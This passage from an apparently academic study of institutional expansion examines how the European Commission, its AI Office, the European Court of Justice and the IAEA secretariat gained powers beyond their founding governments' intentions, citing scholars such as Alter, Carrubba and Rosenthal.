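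The Commission can also manipulate procedure. In the early 1990s it wanted a law on working time that Britain would have vetoed, so it based the proposal on a treaty article about health and safety, which required only a qualified majority. More recently, it put the details of an insurance law into a single text of almost 800 pages, though it could have issued them as 53 separate acts. The Council and the Parliament had a limited time to accept or reject the whole text.

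These examples show that the Commission has more influence than a list of its formal powers would suggest, but Blom-Hansen describes opportunities and does not measure how often the Commission succeeds in using them. Governments also respond, as when the Council complained about the bundling of rules and the institutions agreed in 2016 to restrict it. Blom-Hansen also lists occasions when the Commission tried to hand decisions back to the member states, including on competition policy in 2002 and the authorization of genetically modified crops in 2015.

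Hodson and Blom-Hansen also measure different things. A secretariat can greatly influence the content of ordinary laws without its mandate growing. Most of Blom-Hansen's evidence concerns this kind of influence, so it does little to weaken Hodson's finding that the Commission sought few new powers in the crisis.

### The AI Office

The Commission needed only its power to organise its own departments to create the European AI Office, which it set up by its own decision in January 2024 inside its directorate for digital policy. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, passed later that year and gave the Office its main task, supervising general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can serve many different purposes. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Legally, the powers belong to the Commission as a whole, and the Act treats the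 Office as the part of the Commission that exercises them.

The push for an AI Office and for separate rules on general-purpose models came at least partly from legislators, although the sequence makes it look as though officials built an office first and found it a mandate afterwards. The Commission's original draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained neither. The Council and the Parliament brought general-purpose models into the law during the negotiations, and the Parliament asked for an AI office, though it wanted a more independent one. Negotiators for both institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month before the Commission decided to set up the office.

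This is a case of wanted delegation. The Commission chose the timing and kept the Office in-house, a gain for the Commission over the independent body the Parliament had suggested. But the legislators gave the Office the task that made it important, and they wrote that task into law, where it is likely to last. On the middle part of the test, the evidence points away from the officials, because they had asked for less in their own draft.

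In November 2025 the Commission sought more powers for the AI Office by proposing amendments to the AI Act, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would give the Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. This was ordinary entrepreneurship, because officials began it and it would move work from national authorities to Brussels. But amending the Act in 2026 required the consent of both the Council and the Parliament, so powers that the Office gains in this way are not slack.

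Slack is more likely to appear in enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines without seeking the Council's approval in each case. It can also adjust the threshold of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, unless the Council or the Parliament objects. As with Article 90, much depends on how boldly officials read the text. France waited nearly three years for a judgment on its challenge to the first telecoms directive, and two months of enforcement are too few to show how the AI Office will read its powers or whether governments will resist.

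## The European Court of Justice: rulings that governments found hard to reverse

Unlike a secretariat, the European Court of Justice does not draft laws or run programmes, and it cannot take up an issue until somebody brings it a case. But its judges acquired a power that the member states had not given them, and they have kept it for sixty years. The founding governments wanted a court mainly to stop the Commission from exceeding its authority. Over time, people and companies became able to use it, with the help of national judges, to challenge their own governments' laws.

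Each government nominates one judge for a renewable six-year term. The judges vote in secret and publish a single judgment without dissents, so a government can't tell whether its nominee sided with it. For *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), Alter asked judges and officials from several countries how governments chose their nominees. Party ties, legal background and knowledge of French all mattered, and she found appointments meant to limit judicial activism only in France and Germany.

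### Are judges agents or trustees?

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that governments delegate for two reasons. One is to get help with their work, for which they look for an agent who will act as they would. The other is to make a promise believable, such as a promise to open their markets. For this they choose a judge who will not obey them, because a judge who gave way whenever a government wanted to shelter a firm would make the promise worthless. Majone compared this relationship to a trust, in which the trustee manages property for a beneficiary and does not take orders from the person who handed it over.

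Alter later applied the idea to international courts in general. She argues that states choose judges for their professional standing and that threats to punish them have little effect, so a government that dislikes a ruling has to win a legal argument. Stone Sweet and Brunell go further in *How the European Legal System Works* (2012), calling the European Court a trustee with the power to determine the scope of its own authority.

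If they are right, "slack" may be the wrong word for what the judges did, because the governments wanted them to be independent. That is a good answer to a government that complains about losing a case under a rule it signed, but it is less convincing when the judges enlarge their own jurisdiction. A trustee who rewrites the trust deed has also gone beyond what the founder agreed to. The governments could want impartial judges and still want their jurisdiction to be narrow, so whether the Court escaped their control depends on how much jurisdiction they gave it in 1957.

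### The job that governments had in mind

According to Alter, the member governments gave the Court three tasks. It was to keep the Commission and the Council within their powers, settle disputes over vague passages in European law, and hear charges that a member state had broken the treaty. Only the Commission or another member state could bring these charges. The governments had even made enforcement weaker than under their earlier coal and steel treaty, which had allowed European institutions to fine offenders. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Court could declare that a government was at fault but could not penalize it.

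The treaty also created the preliminary reference, which later became the source of the Court's power. A national judge who is unsure what European law means can pause a case, send the Court a question, and decide the case once the Court has answered. The negotiators expected this to help with disputes about European rules themselves, such as a farmer's complaint that officials had misapplied a subsidy regulation. They did not intend it as a way to test national laws against the treaty. Alter bases this account of their intentions on interviews with negotiators and on the debates in which national parliaments ratified the treaty.

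### How the Court gained the help of national judges

A Dutch transport firm, Van Gend en Loos, challenged a customs charge on a chemical it had imported from West Germany. The treaty forbade member states to raise tariffs on each other's goods, and the firm argued that the Netherlands had done so. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court whether a private company could rely on the treaty at all. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments said it could not, because a treaty binds states and only the Commission or another state could complain. In 1963 the Court sided with the firm, holding that the treaty had created "a new legal order of international law", whose subjects included individuals as well as states. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call direct effect, people can invoke a sufficiently clear European rule in their own national courts.

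Direct effect would have achieved little if a parliament could escape a European rule by passing a new statute. The Court addressed this a year later in *Costa v ENEL*. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalization of the power industry. The Court established the doctrine of supremacy, which holds that European law prevails over national law, including later statutes.

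Together, the two doctrines turned the preliminary reference into a means of enforcement. A trader sues in a local court and claims that a national law breaks the treaty. The local judge asks the Court what the treaty means. The Court replies that it cannot judge national law, but explains whether a law of that general type would be compatible with the treaty. Federico Mancini, a judge on the Court, admitted that this only paid lip service to the limits in the treaty. He wrote that the national judge is "led hand in hand as far as the door" and merely has to step through it.

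The final order therefore comes from a national court. A minister can dismiss a declaration by foreign judges as an intrusion, and voters may even approve. A domestic judgment is much harder to ignore, because it gives the winner an enforceable claim and the government's own courts will apply it again in the next case.

In *Lütticke* (1966), the Court held that companies could invoke the treaty's ban on discriminatory taxes before national judges. The ruling led to hundreds of thousands of claims for refunds of a German tax on imports. The German finance ministry declared the ruling invalid and told customs officials and tax courts to ignore it. The tax courts refused and continued to examine case by case whether the tax was discriminatory. Lawyers published articles about the attempt to intimidate plaintiffs, and members of parliament asked how such an order could be compatible with the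 rule of law.

The government then stopped trying to defy the Court and turned to better legal arguments. Its lawyers brought a test case to show that a different article applied, one that private parties could not invoke. The Court agreed, and the plaintiffs lost their claims. But to win, the government had to accept the Court's authority to settle the question. The doctrine in *Lütticke* also survived, and other plaintiffs later used it against Germany and the rest of the member states.

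National judges had their own reasons to cooperate. In most of the founding states, ordinary courts could not set aside a statute on any ground until European law gave them one. But in the 1960s the Italian Constitutional Court and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to put European law above later national statutes. The Conseil d'État kept refusing until 1989.

### Why governments did not react sooner

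The governments almost certainly knew about these doctrines, because their lawyers had argued against them in court. Alter attributes the governments' inaction to the different time horizons of politicians and judges. A minister facing the next election cares about a ruling's immediate effects, while a judge can accept a small result today to establish a principle that will matter in ten years.

The Court repeatedly announced new principles in cases where they had little immediate effect. *Costa* established supremacy but left the nationalization in place, so the Italian government had nothing to defy. The legal scholar Trevor Hartley says the Court regularly states a doctrine with several qualifications, waits to see whether anyone protests, and then removes the qualifications in later cases. The Commission helped by picking cases that would build doctrine and avoiding those that would anger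 governments, a former head of its legal service told Alter.

At least one national leader saw the danger. Charles de Gaulle asked in 1968 for the Court's powers to be revised, according to his former prime minister Michel Debré, but the other governments would not reopen the treaty, least of all for France. Their wait-and-see approach was more reasonable than it looks now, because there was little European law to enforce in the 1960s, few national courts sent questions to the Court, and the governments thought they could prevent trouble by vetoing laws they disliked. A French legal adviser told Alter that the Court did not matter until the 1980s because it had previously dealt in principles without any reality.

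### Cassis de Dijon and the meaning of no agreement

*Cassis de Dijon* gave those principles practical effect. The German retailer Rewe wanted to import the French blackcurrant liqueur, which contains 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required at least 25% for fruit liqueurs. In 1979 the Court held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully made and sold in France unless the restriction was necessary for a purpose such as public health or consumer protection, and that the alcohol minimum did not meet that test.

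The ruling changed what would happen if governments failed to agree. Before it, they could open the market in liqueurs by negotiating a common European standard, which required a unanimous vote. If the talks failed, Germany kept its rule and weaker French liqueurs stayed off the German market, so a German government that liked the rule could wait. After the ruling, if talks failed, weaker French liqueurs could be sold in Germany while German ones still had to meet the stricter rule. Germany now had a reason to want a common standard, and France had less reason to offer concessions for one.

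The same shift affected thousands of other products. Governments no longer had to negotiate over whether to admit each other's goods, and could concentrate on the rules a country could still defend on grounds of health, safety or fairness. The Commission encouraged this in 1980 by publishing a broad reading of the judgment and announcing that it would draft common standards mainly for the remaining cases. Moravcsik's objection that mutual recognition was coming anyway casts more doubt on the claim that the Court caused the single market than on the claim that it changed each government's bargaining position in the meantime, because a government that disliked the new default could no longer restore the old one alone.

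### Why reversal is hard

New legislation can reverse a ruling that interprets an ordinary European law, and in most fields today it can pass without unanimity. To reverse a ruling that interprets the treaty, such as *Cassis* or the rulings on direct effect and supremacy, governments must unanimously agree to amend the treaty.

Alter uses the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's idea of a joint-decision trap to explain why such amendments are rare. The trap arises when a central decision needs the agreement of all or nearly all member governments and the existing policy continues if they fail to agree. As in the five-state example, unanimity protects any ruling that at least one government wants to keep. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg have usually defended the Court, where a small country's judge has the same vote as a large country's. Germany often joined them. Even calling a conference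 to amend the treaty is risky, since any government can add its own demands to the agenda.

Ordinary laws are easier to change, but Alter found that governments had rewritten surprisingly few of them in response to rulings. A ruling usually hurts some countries but not others, and a government may find it easier to interpret the ruling narrowly or compensate the people it affects.

A later dispute over working hours shows how a ruling can survive when many governments want to reverse it. In 2000 and 2003 the Court held that the time doctors spend on call at a hospital counts as working time, even while they sleep. The rulings interpreted the working-time law that the Commission had based on health and safety to get around a British veto. They left hospitals across Europe with too few doctors. The Commission proposed an amendment in 2004 and the Council eventually agreed on a text, but the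 Parliament opposed it, and negotiations collapsed in 2009. The Court's interpretation remained the law, though more governments had meanwhile avoided much of the damage by using a clause that let individual workers opt out of the weekly limit.

Britain tried to weaken the Court during the treaty negotiations of 1996–97. Some British Conservatives wanted a political body that could veto or delay its rulings. The other governments refused to renegotiate the Court's existing powers, so Britain proposed milder changes, including an appeal procedure in which the Court would reconsider its own decisions and a limit on damages for governments that had acted in good faith. The others rejected these too. In March 1996, during the talks, the Court ruled that governments could owe compensation for breaking European law. The ruling came in cases that Spanish fishermen had brought against Britain and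 a French brewery had brought against Germany, the ally Britain was hoping to win over.

Governments used their veto effectively where the Court had no powers yet. The Maastricht Treaty excluded it almost entirely from foreign policy, policing and migration. When the Amsterdam Treaty extended its role to asylum and border policy, only national courts of last instance could send it questions, because they were the least likely to send awkward ones. In policing, each government could decide whether its courts could send questions, and the treaty ruled out direct effect. The Lisbon Treaty lifted most of these restrictions from 2009, though foreign policy is still largely outside the Court's jurisdiction.

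### The Barber Protocol

The governments did once amend the treaty to limit a ruling. The British insurer Guardian Royal Exchange made Douglas Barber redundant when he was 52. A woman of his age would have received a pension at once, but he had to wait. In May 1990 the Court held that a company pension is a form of pay, so the treaty's rule on equal pay applied and the scheme could not set different pension ages for men and women.

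For decades, pension funds had set their contributions on the assumption of different pension ages for men and women, and equalizing everyone's benefits would have been very expensive. The Court had tried to prevent this by declaring that people could not use the judgment to claim pensions from before its date. But it did not make clear whether someone who retired in 1995 could claim equal treatment for work done in 1975. The governments were then negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, and they added a protocol that gave the answer they preferred. Only work after 17 May 1990 would count, except for people who had already started legal proceedings.

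The Court adopted the same reading in October 1993, a few weeks before the treaty took effect. A year later, though, it held that the protocol covered only the level of benefits, so people whom a scheme had unlawfully excluded, often women working part-time, could claim membership for periods as far back as 1976.

Barber shows that governments can agree unanimously when a ruling threatens them all with a similar bill. They saved a great deal of money, but they were choosing between two readings of an unclear judgment, and they left alone the principle that company pensions are pay. It is hard to tell how much the episode frightened the judges. In 1995, Mancini listed the protocol among the reasons for what he called a "retreat from activism". Alter doubts that the retreat went very far, citing the compensation rulings of 1996.

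### Would governments have created these powers themselves?

The Court's case meets the test for institutional expansion better than any of the Commission's. The judges started the change, it has lasted, and there is unusually good evidence that governments would not have made it themselves. Their lawyers opposed it in court, and its main advances came while governments were reining in European institutions elsewhere. At Maastricht they declined to write supremacy into the treaty, and they kept the preliminary reference out of new fields or restricted it.

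Geoffrey Garrett argued that if governments neither changed nor evaded the legal system, it must have served their interests. Alter calls this a tautology, because governments also leave a system in place when they want to change it but cannot. Later events complicate her account slightly, because in 2004 every government signed a constitution for Europe that explicitly stated the supremacy of European law. After French and Dutch voters rejected it, the governments moved the principle to a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty. By then they had evidently come to accept the principle, but they had lived under it for forty years, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they would have agreed to in 1964.

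Slippage therefore fairly describes how the Court gained its jurisdiction, even if judges are trustees in other respects. Political scientists have used data to debate the separate question of whether governments still influence how judges use that jurisdiction.

### The dispute over override

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, tested whether the Court adjusts its rulings to what governments will tolerate. Governments may submit written observations in cases to which they are not a party, and the study used these to identify the outcomes governments wanted. The data cover some 3,176 legal questions in rulings from 1987 to 1997. For each question, they recorded which side won and which side the governments had supported, giving more weight to governments with more votes in the Council. As a rough measure of legal merit, they used the opinion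 of the advocate general, an official of the Court who recommends a decision before the judges rule.

Carrubba and colleagues argue that judges face two threats. Governments acting together may override a ruling, so they expect judges to favour the side with more voting power behind it. A single government may also refuse to comply, which is safer if other governments sympathize. They therefore expect the observations of third governments to matter most when a government is a party to the case. The researchers concluded that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the Court's decisions.

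They made the data and code public, with *Replication Instructions*. Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, used the same data to reach the opposite conclusion, that the threat of override was not credible. They also argued that noncompliance prompts legal action rather than paralysing the legal system. A government that breaks the rules gives companies and the Commission a reason to sue, and each lawsuit gives the judges another chance to rule. When governments did move to nullify a controversial judgment, the Court continued on the same course.

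The voting rules of the time lend some support to the first of these points. With twelve member states, a qualified majority was 54 of 76 votes. The five largest countries had 48 votes between them, so even if they all agreed, they needed at least two more governments to change an ordinary law. They also needed a proposal from the Commission, which often sided with the Court. Few cases drew observations from seven governments, let alone seven that agreed.

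The two teams seem to mean different things by a credible threat. For Stone Sweet and Brunell, a threat is credible only if governments can assemble the votes they need. In Carrubba and colleagues' measure, the threat is a matter of degree, and each additional government on one side increases it somewhat. A judge could reasonably respond to a small risk of a very bad outcome, but this reasoning makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any opposition raises the risk a little.

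Stone Sweet and Brunell also used the data to compare intergovernmentalism, the view of integration that Moravcsik represents, with neofunctionalism, which goes back to Haas. They reported that neofunctionalism won "in a landslide". In *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012), Carrubba and colleagues rejected both the theoretical criticism and the new results. They re-examined the neofunctionalist hypotheses and found no support for them in the data.

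Neither side could settle why rulings follow governments' observations, to the extent that they do. The judges may fear a reaction. But a government's brief may contain a good legal argument that the advocate general's opinion does not fully capture, and governments may file more readily when they expect to win. The title of Stone Sweet and Brunell's working paper suggests another possibility, majoritarian activism, in which judges impose solutions that most governments would support but a few can block in the Council. Such judges would study the observations to learn what the majority wanted and rule accordingly, even if they did not fear override.

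Carrubba and colleagues' data also begin more than twenty years after *Van Gend en Loos*. A court that defers to governments in many everyday cases can still owe its power to a few early cases in which it did not. Alter's history and these statistics are therefore easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests.

### Later evidence on whether judges fear an override

One way to separate these explanations is to compare cases in which governments could override the Court by qualified majority with cases in which they would need unanimity. A good legal argument should be equally persuasive in both. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin made this comparison in 2016 using preliminary references from 1997 to 2008. They argued that judges cannot be sure how governments would vote on an override, so they have reason to heed even a distant threat, and more reason where a qualified majority is enough.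 The Court followed governments' positions more closely where a majority could change the law, as Tsebelis and Garrett's account of the Court after 1987 would also predict.

The result is better evidence of caution than the earlier correlation, but it is not conclusive, because treaty cases differ from cases about ordinary laws in subject matter as well as in the voting rule. In a separate study with two legal scholars, Larsson and Naurin found that the Court cites more of its earlier judgments when it rules against the positions of governments. This suggests that judges can also respond to opposition by strengthening their legal argument and leaving the outcome unchanged. *Tending the bar*, a paper on how the Court assigns its cases, treats the moderating effect as established, and describes even this highly independent court as tempering its rulings in response to governments' signals.

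Dorte Martinsen studied what legislators do after a ruling and found that they have more influence than a count of formal overrides would suggest. They may write a judgment into law but add conditions, as they did when they regulated patients' rights to treatment in other member states. The Court forced the subject onto their agenda, but they still decided many of the details.

### Resistance by national courts

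Alter thought other international courts would struggle to copy the Court's success mainly because they have no comparable link to domestic courts. That link also limits the Court, because it depends on national judges to apply its rulings and they can refuse.

In 1974 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court announced that it would check European measures against the German constitution so long as the Community did not protect fundamental rights equally well. The European Court had begun to develop such protections, and in 1986 the German judges suspended their reviews for as long as the protection lasted. In 1993 they claimed a further right to decide whether European institutions had stayed within the powers Germany had agreed to transfer, but for many years they did not use it against any European measure. The Czech Constitutional Court refused to follow a European ruling before the German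 court did, in a 2012 case on pensions, and so did the Danish Supreme Court, in a 2016 case on age discrimination.

The most serious clash came in May 2020, over the European Central Bank's programme of buying government bonds, which by then exceeded €2 trillion. German plaintiffs argued that the bank was making economic policy, for which it had no mandate. Germany's Constitutional Court had referred the case to the European Court, which upheld the programme in 2018. In 2020 the German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that the European Court's judgment was incomprehensible and therefore not binding in Germany. They held that the bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. If it failed to show this within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

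The European Court replied in a press release that it alone could declare an act of an EU institution unlawful. The European Central Bank supplied documents about its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching the supremacy of EU law, and closed them a few months later, after the German government formally affirmed that principle.

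The ruling reversed nothing, but it shows that a mandate can meet resistance even when the principals are content. The German government had not asked for the case and did not want the conflict. Private plaintiffs and a national court forced an institution that does not normally explain itself to anyone in Berlin to give reasons for its policy.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in 2021, holding that parts of the EU treaties, as the European Court interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. The European Court had been ruling against changes to the Polish judiciary that gave politicians more control over judges, so the tribunal's decision protected the government of the day. The Commission sued, and in December 2025 the European Court ruled that Poland had broken EU law through the tribunal's decisions. It also found that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial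 court, because some of its members had been appointed irregularly. By then Poland had a new government, which also no longer treated the tribunal as properly composed.

Slovakia's government took a different route in September 2025, when parliament amended the constitution to assert national sovereignty over identity, particularly in cultural and ethical matters such as family law. Two months later the Commission opened proceedings, arguing that the amendment conflicts with the supremacy of EU law. A Slovak judge may now have to set aside the national constitution to apply a European Court ruling on these matters.

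## The IAEA secretariat: new inspection methods after Iraq and the dispute over their use

People who want an international inspectorate for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency has weaker legal powers than the European Commission. It cannot make law for its members, and it has no court of its own to confirm a bold reading of its mandate. Its inspectors can work in a country only if the government has signed an agreement with the agency and then lets them in. Their job still grew a great deal between 1991 and 1997, as they went from checking the nuclear material that governments reported to also looking for material that governments had hidden.

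### Who decides, and what inspectors may check

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget. The Board of Governors holds most of the power. It consists of 35 member states, including the most advanced nuclear countries, and usually meets five times a year. The Board approves each inspection agreement, decides whether a country has broken one, and can report the country to the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the governors prefer consensus. The Director General runs the secretariat under the Board's authority. Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister, held the post from 1981 to 1997.

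Many developing countries value the agency mainly for its technical assistance, and they have often worried that more inspections would mean less of it. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich centres her history of the agency on its dual role of promoting and controlling nuclear technology.

The agency calls its inspections and the accompanying accounting checks "safeguards". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, under comprehensive safeguards agreements. A committee of member states wrote the model agreement in 1970 and 1971. The safeguards are meant to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material to weapons.

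The model's opening articles give the agency both a right and a duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material, and the committee rejected one government's proposal to confine inspectors to what a state had reported. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that the detailed procedures are much narrower. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Governments did not have to report trade in nuclear equipment, or say where they kept uranium that was not yet pure enough for enrichment or fuel. They could wait to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. To go beyond these limits, the Director General had to request a special inspection on the ground that his information was not adequate for the agency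 to do its job.

David Fischer, a former senior official who wrote a history of the agency's first forty years, traces many of these limits to industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan. These countries were giving up nuclear weapons and did not want inspectors to burden their nuclear industries as well.

### Twenty years of checking what states declared

The agency did even less than the agreements allowed. It had the right to keep checking a plant's design after the plant opened, but rarely did so. It did not systematically read scientific journals or other public sources for signs of hidden work. Officials came to see special inspections as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that everyone assumed national intelligence services would spot a secret programme and tell the agency where to look. Trevor Findlay, who has studied the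 culture of the agency's inspectorate, describes an accountant's mentality among its staff.

The staff were hardly shirking, because most governments liked cheap, predictable inspections and had settled on the same narrow version of the job.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and they found a large nuclear weapons programme. Before the war, IAEA inspectors had been visiting three declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre: two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Iraq had separated plutonium and run uranium enrichment equipment in other buildings on the same site, and it had larger plants elsewhere in the country. It had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate domestically and imported specialized equipment, and the IAEA would not normally have learned of either. Some of the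 biggest plants were unfinished, so Iraq had no firm obligation to report them yet.

At least one government had suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about the plant, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence.

### Reviving old powers and asking for new ones

In 1991 Blix told a US Senate committee that inspectors needed better access to information, to suspicious locations and to the Security Council. That November the secretariat gave the Board its first proposals for changes, which relied on powers the agency already had.

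In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, including at undeclared sites, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". The secretariat had wanted to use information from other governments, including intelligence. Some governors opposed this, and the Board left it out of its decision. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission, and the German governor insisted that the Director General could use any information he had, whatever its source.

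The other proposal was that governments tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Several countries replied that early designs were too vague to be useful or too expensive to collect. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested supplying the information in stages. The secretariat revised the proposal accordingly, and the Board accepted it. Each government still had to put the new deadline into its own detailed arrangements with the agency.

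The secretariat was less successful when it asked for something new. In January 1992 it proposed that states report their production, imports and exports of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check whether traded equipment had arrived and was in use as declared. Within weeks, Blix asked the Board to put off considering the checks. Canada welcomed the retreat, and Japan objected that the equipment proposals went beyond the model agreement. By May the secretariat had dropped the production reports and the routine checks, and by January 1993 it had also dropped the reports on equipment imports.

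The secretariat had taken its list of equipment largely from groups of exporting countries, which developing countries regarded as clubs that excluded them. The United States suggested that changes to the list take effect automatically unless a government objected. The developing countries held out until the Board kept the right to approve each change. The scheme that remained was voluntary and covered the reporting of trade in nuclear material and exports of certain equipment.

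### The special inspection in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country told the agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Inspectors took samples from the plant, and the laboratory results pointed to several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had admitted. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two nearby structures that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Analysis of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

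North Korea said the structures were military and refused access. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and when North Korea refused again, he took the matter to the Board. The secretariat showed the governors the American images. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board was "stunned to silence". It then declared access essential and urgent. The agency had carried out only one special inspection before, in Romania, where a new government had requested it to clear up its predecessor's activities.

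North Korea responded by threatening to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. The United States eventually negotiated a freeze of the known plants, which the agency supervised.

The Board left intelligence out of its decision on special inspections, but a year later it had accepted the use of intelligence in practice. This was a lasting gain for the secretariat. However, the secretariat had relied on one powerful member for the images, and it never got the inspection it had demanded. The agency did not demand another special inspection in the next three decades.

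### Programme 93+2

In September 1992 Blix asked a standing group of outside safeguards experts how the agency could detect hidden activities without spending more. Their April 1993 report recommended more use of public information and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and water to look for traces of nuclear work. It also suggested borrowing from the new Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany worried that the agency would come to look like an international police force, and Spain rejected any substantial budget increase.

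The secretariat then set up a small team to work out the technical, financial and legal consequences. It was to report within two years of 1993, which is why the project was called Programme 93+2. The team ran field trials with governments that volunteered, and the secretariat presented the results to the Board in February 1995.

By then the main question was how much the agency could do under the agreements it already had. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the *Review*, describe the two answers the secretariat set out. On the broad reading, the agency had a duty to verify that states were hiding nothing, so the agreements must also give it the means. The narrow reading allowed the agency only the powers that the agreements explicitly gave it.

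Egypt preferred the narrow reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said measures beyond the existing agreements needed each state's explicit and voluntary consent. Spain leaned towards the broad reading and suggested the Board might simply declare how it interpreted the agreements. The secretariat, more cautious than Spain, replied that the Board could choose a liberal interpretation, but that officials should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, because each was a contract with a particular state.

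The secretariat did not welcome the Spanish suggestion, even though it could have expanded the agency's powers. Inspectors need a government's cooperation every time they visit, and a government that felt tricked could make their work very difficult. The secretariat also pointed out that states could withdraw voluntary permission, so it wanted a firmer legal basis.

In March 1995 the Board agreed that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything on it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The secretariat then divided its measures into two parts, and in June it told the Board that it would go ahead with the first part.

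Part 1 contained measures the secretariat believed it could already take, including environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter, unannounced inspections, remote monitoring, and analysis of public information about a country's whole nuclear programme. The Board "noted" the secretariat's intention rather than voting to approve each measure, on the understanding that officials would consult governments about their concerns. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), by June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, in 26 states.

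Lawyers still disagree about whether the original agreements gave the agency the right to look for undeclared material. The agency's defenders point to the word "all" in the opening articles, to the limit that negotiators rejected in 1970–71, and to the Board's repeated decisions since 1991. The Arms Control Law blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) objects that one such defence relies on a history that contains little about what states other than the United States thought at the time. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that governments' decision to negotiate a separate protocol suggests, at least politically, that the agency lacked the powers in that protocol. This is reasonable for the new rights of access, but it does not show that the agency had no mandate to look for hidden material, because a body can have a duty without having good tools for carrying it out.

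### What states changed in the Additional Protocol

The measures in Part 2 needed new consent from states. The secretariat wrote three full drafts of a protocol for states to add to their safeguards agreements. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee open to all members, and 61 states took part. Its chairman wrote three more drafts. The committee agreed on a text in April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May as the Model Additional Protocol. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the speed of the negotiation to the secretariat's relatively complete draft.

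That draft already reflected five years of bargaining. The United States had wanted states to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and the secretariat's team had listed such equipment among the signs of a weapons programme. The reporting requirement had been dropped by the time the committee met. The table compares some of the secretariat's earlier proposals with the result.

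| Subject | What the secretariat proposed | What states accepted in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in nuclear equipment | Reports on exports and imports, with checks on arrival and use (1992) | Reports on exports, which the importing state confirms if the agency asks |
| Manufacturing | Reports on domestic makers of major nuclear equipment (1995) | Reports on a short list of activities, about half of them related to enrichment |
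| Research | A description of nuclear research at universities, research centres and elsewhere (1995) | Reports on research with government involvement, and "every reasonable effort" to report on some private research |
| Activities near nuclear sites | Information on commercial, industrial and military activities in the vicinity (1995) | "Every reasonable effort" to describe activities that the agency asks about |
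| Notice of a visit | Some inspections without notice (1995) | Usually 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site |

Many governments had no legal power to make private companies report research that involved no nuclear material, or to let foreign inspectors onto private property. The phrase "every reasonable effort" allowed them to sign without amending their constitutions. States also won the right to manage inspectors' access, for example by covering equipment to protect commercial secrets.

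Countries also disagreed about who would be bound. Those without nuclear weapons did not want to accept new burdens that the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT would escape. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that the Board could not have reached consensus if those five had not promised to accept parts of the protocol. The United States accepted all its measures, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry, was reluctant because of the burden on its companies. According to Oliver Meier, a German arms control researcher, it changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

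The secretariat still gained a great deal. In a state with a protocol, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and they receive information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste. They can also ask to visit other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. But the Board's vote alone did not give them these rights, because each state has to conclude its own protocol, and a government that dislikes the new powers can decline to sign.

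Most states have accepted an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with some form of safeguards agreement had one in force on 30 June 2025. The other 47 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran.

### More work on a flat budget

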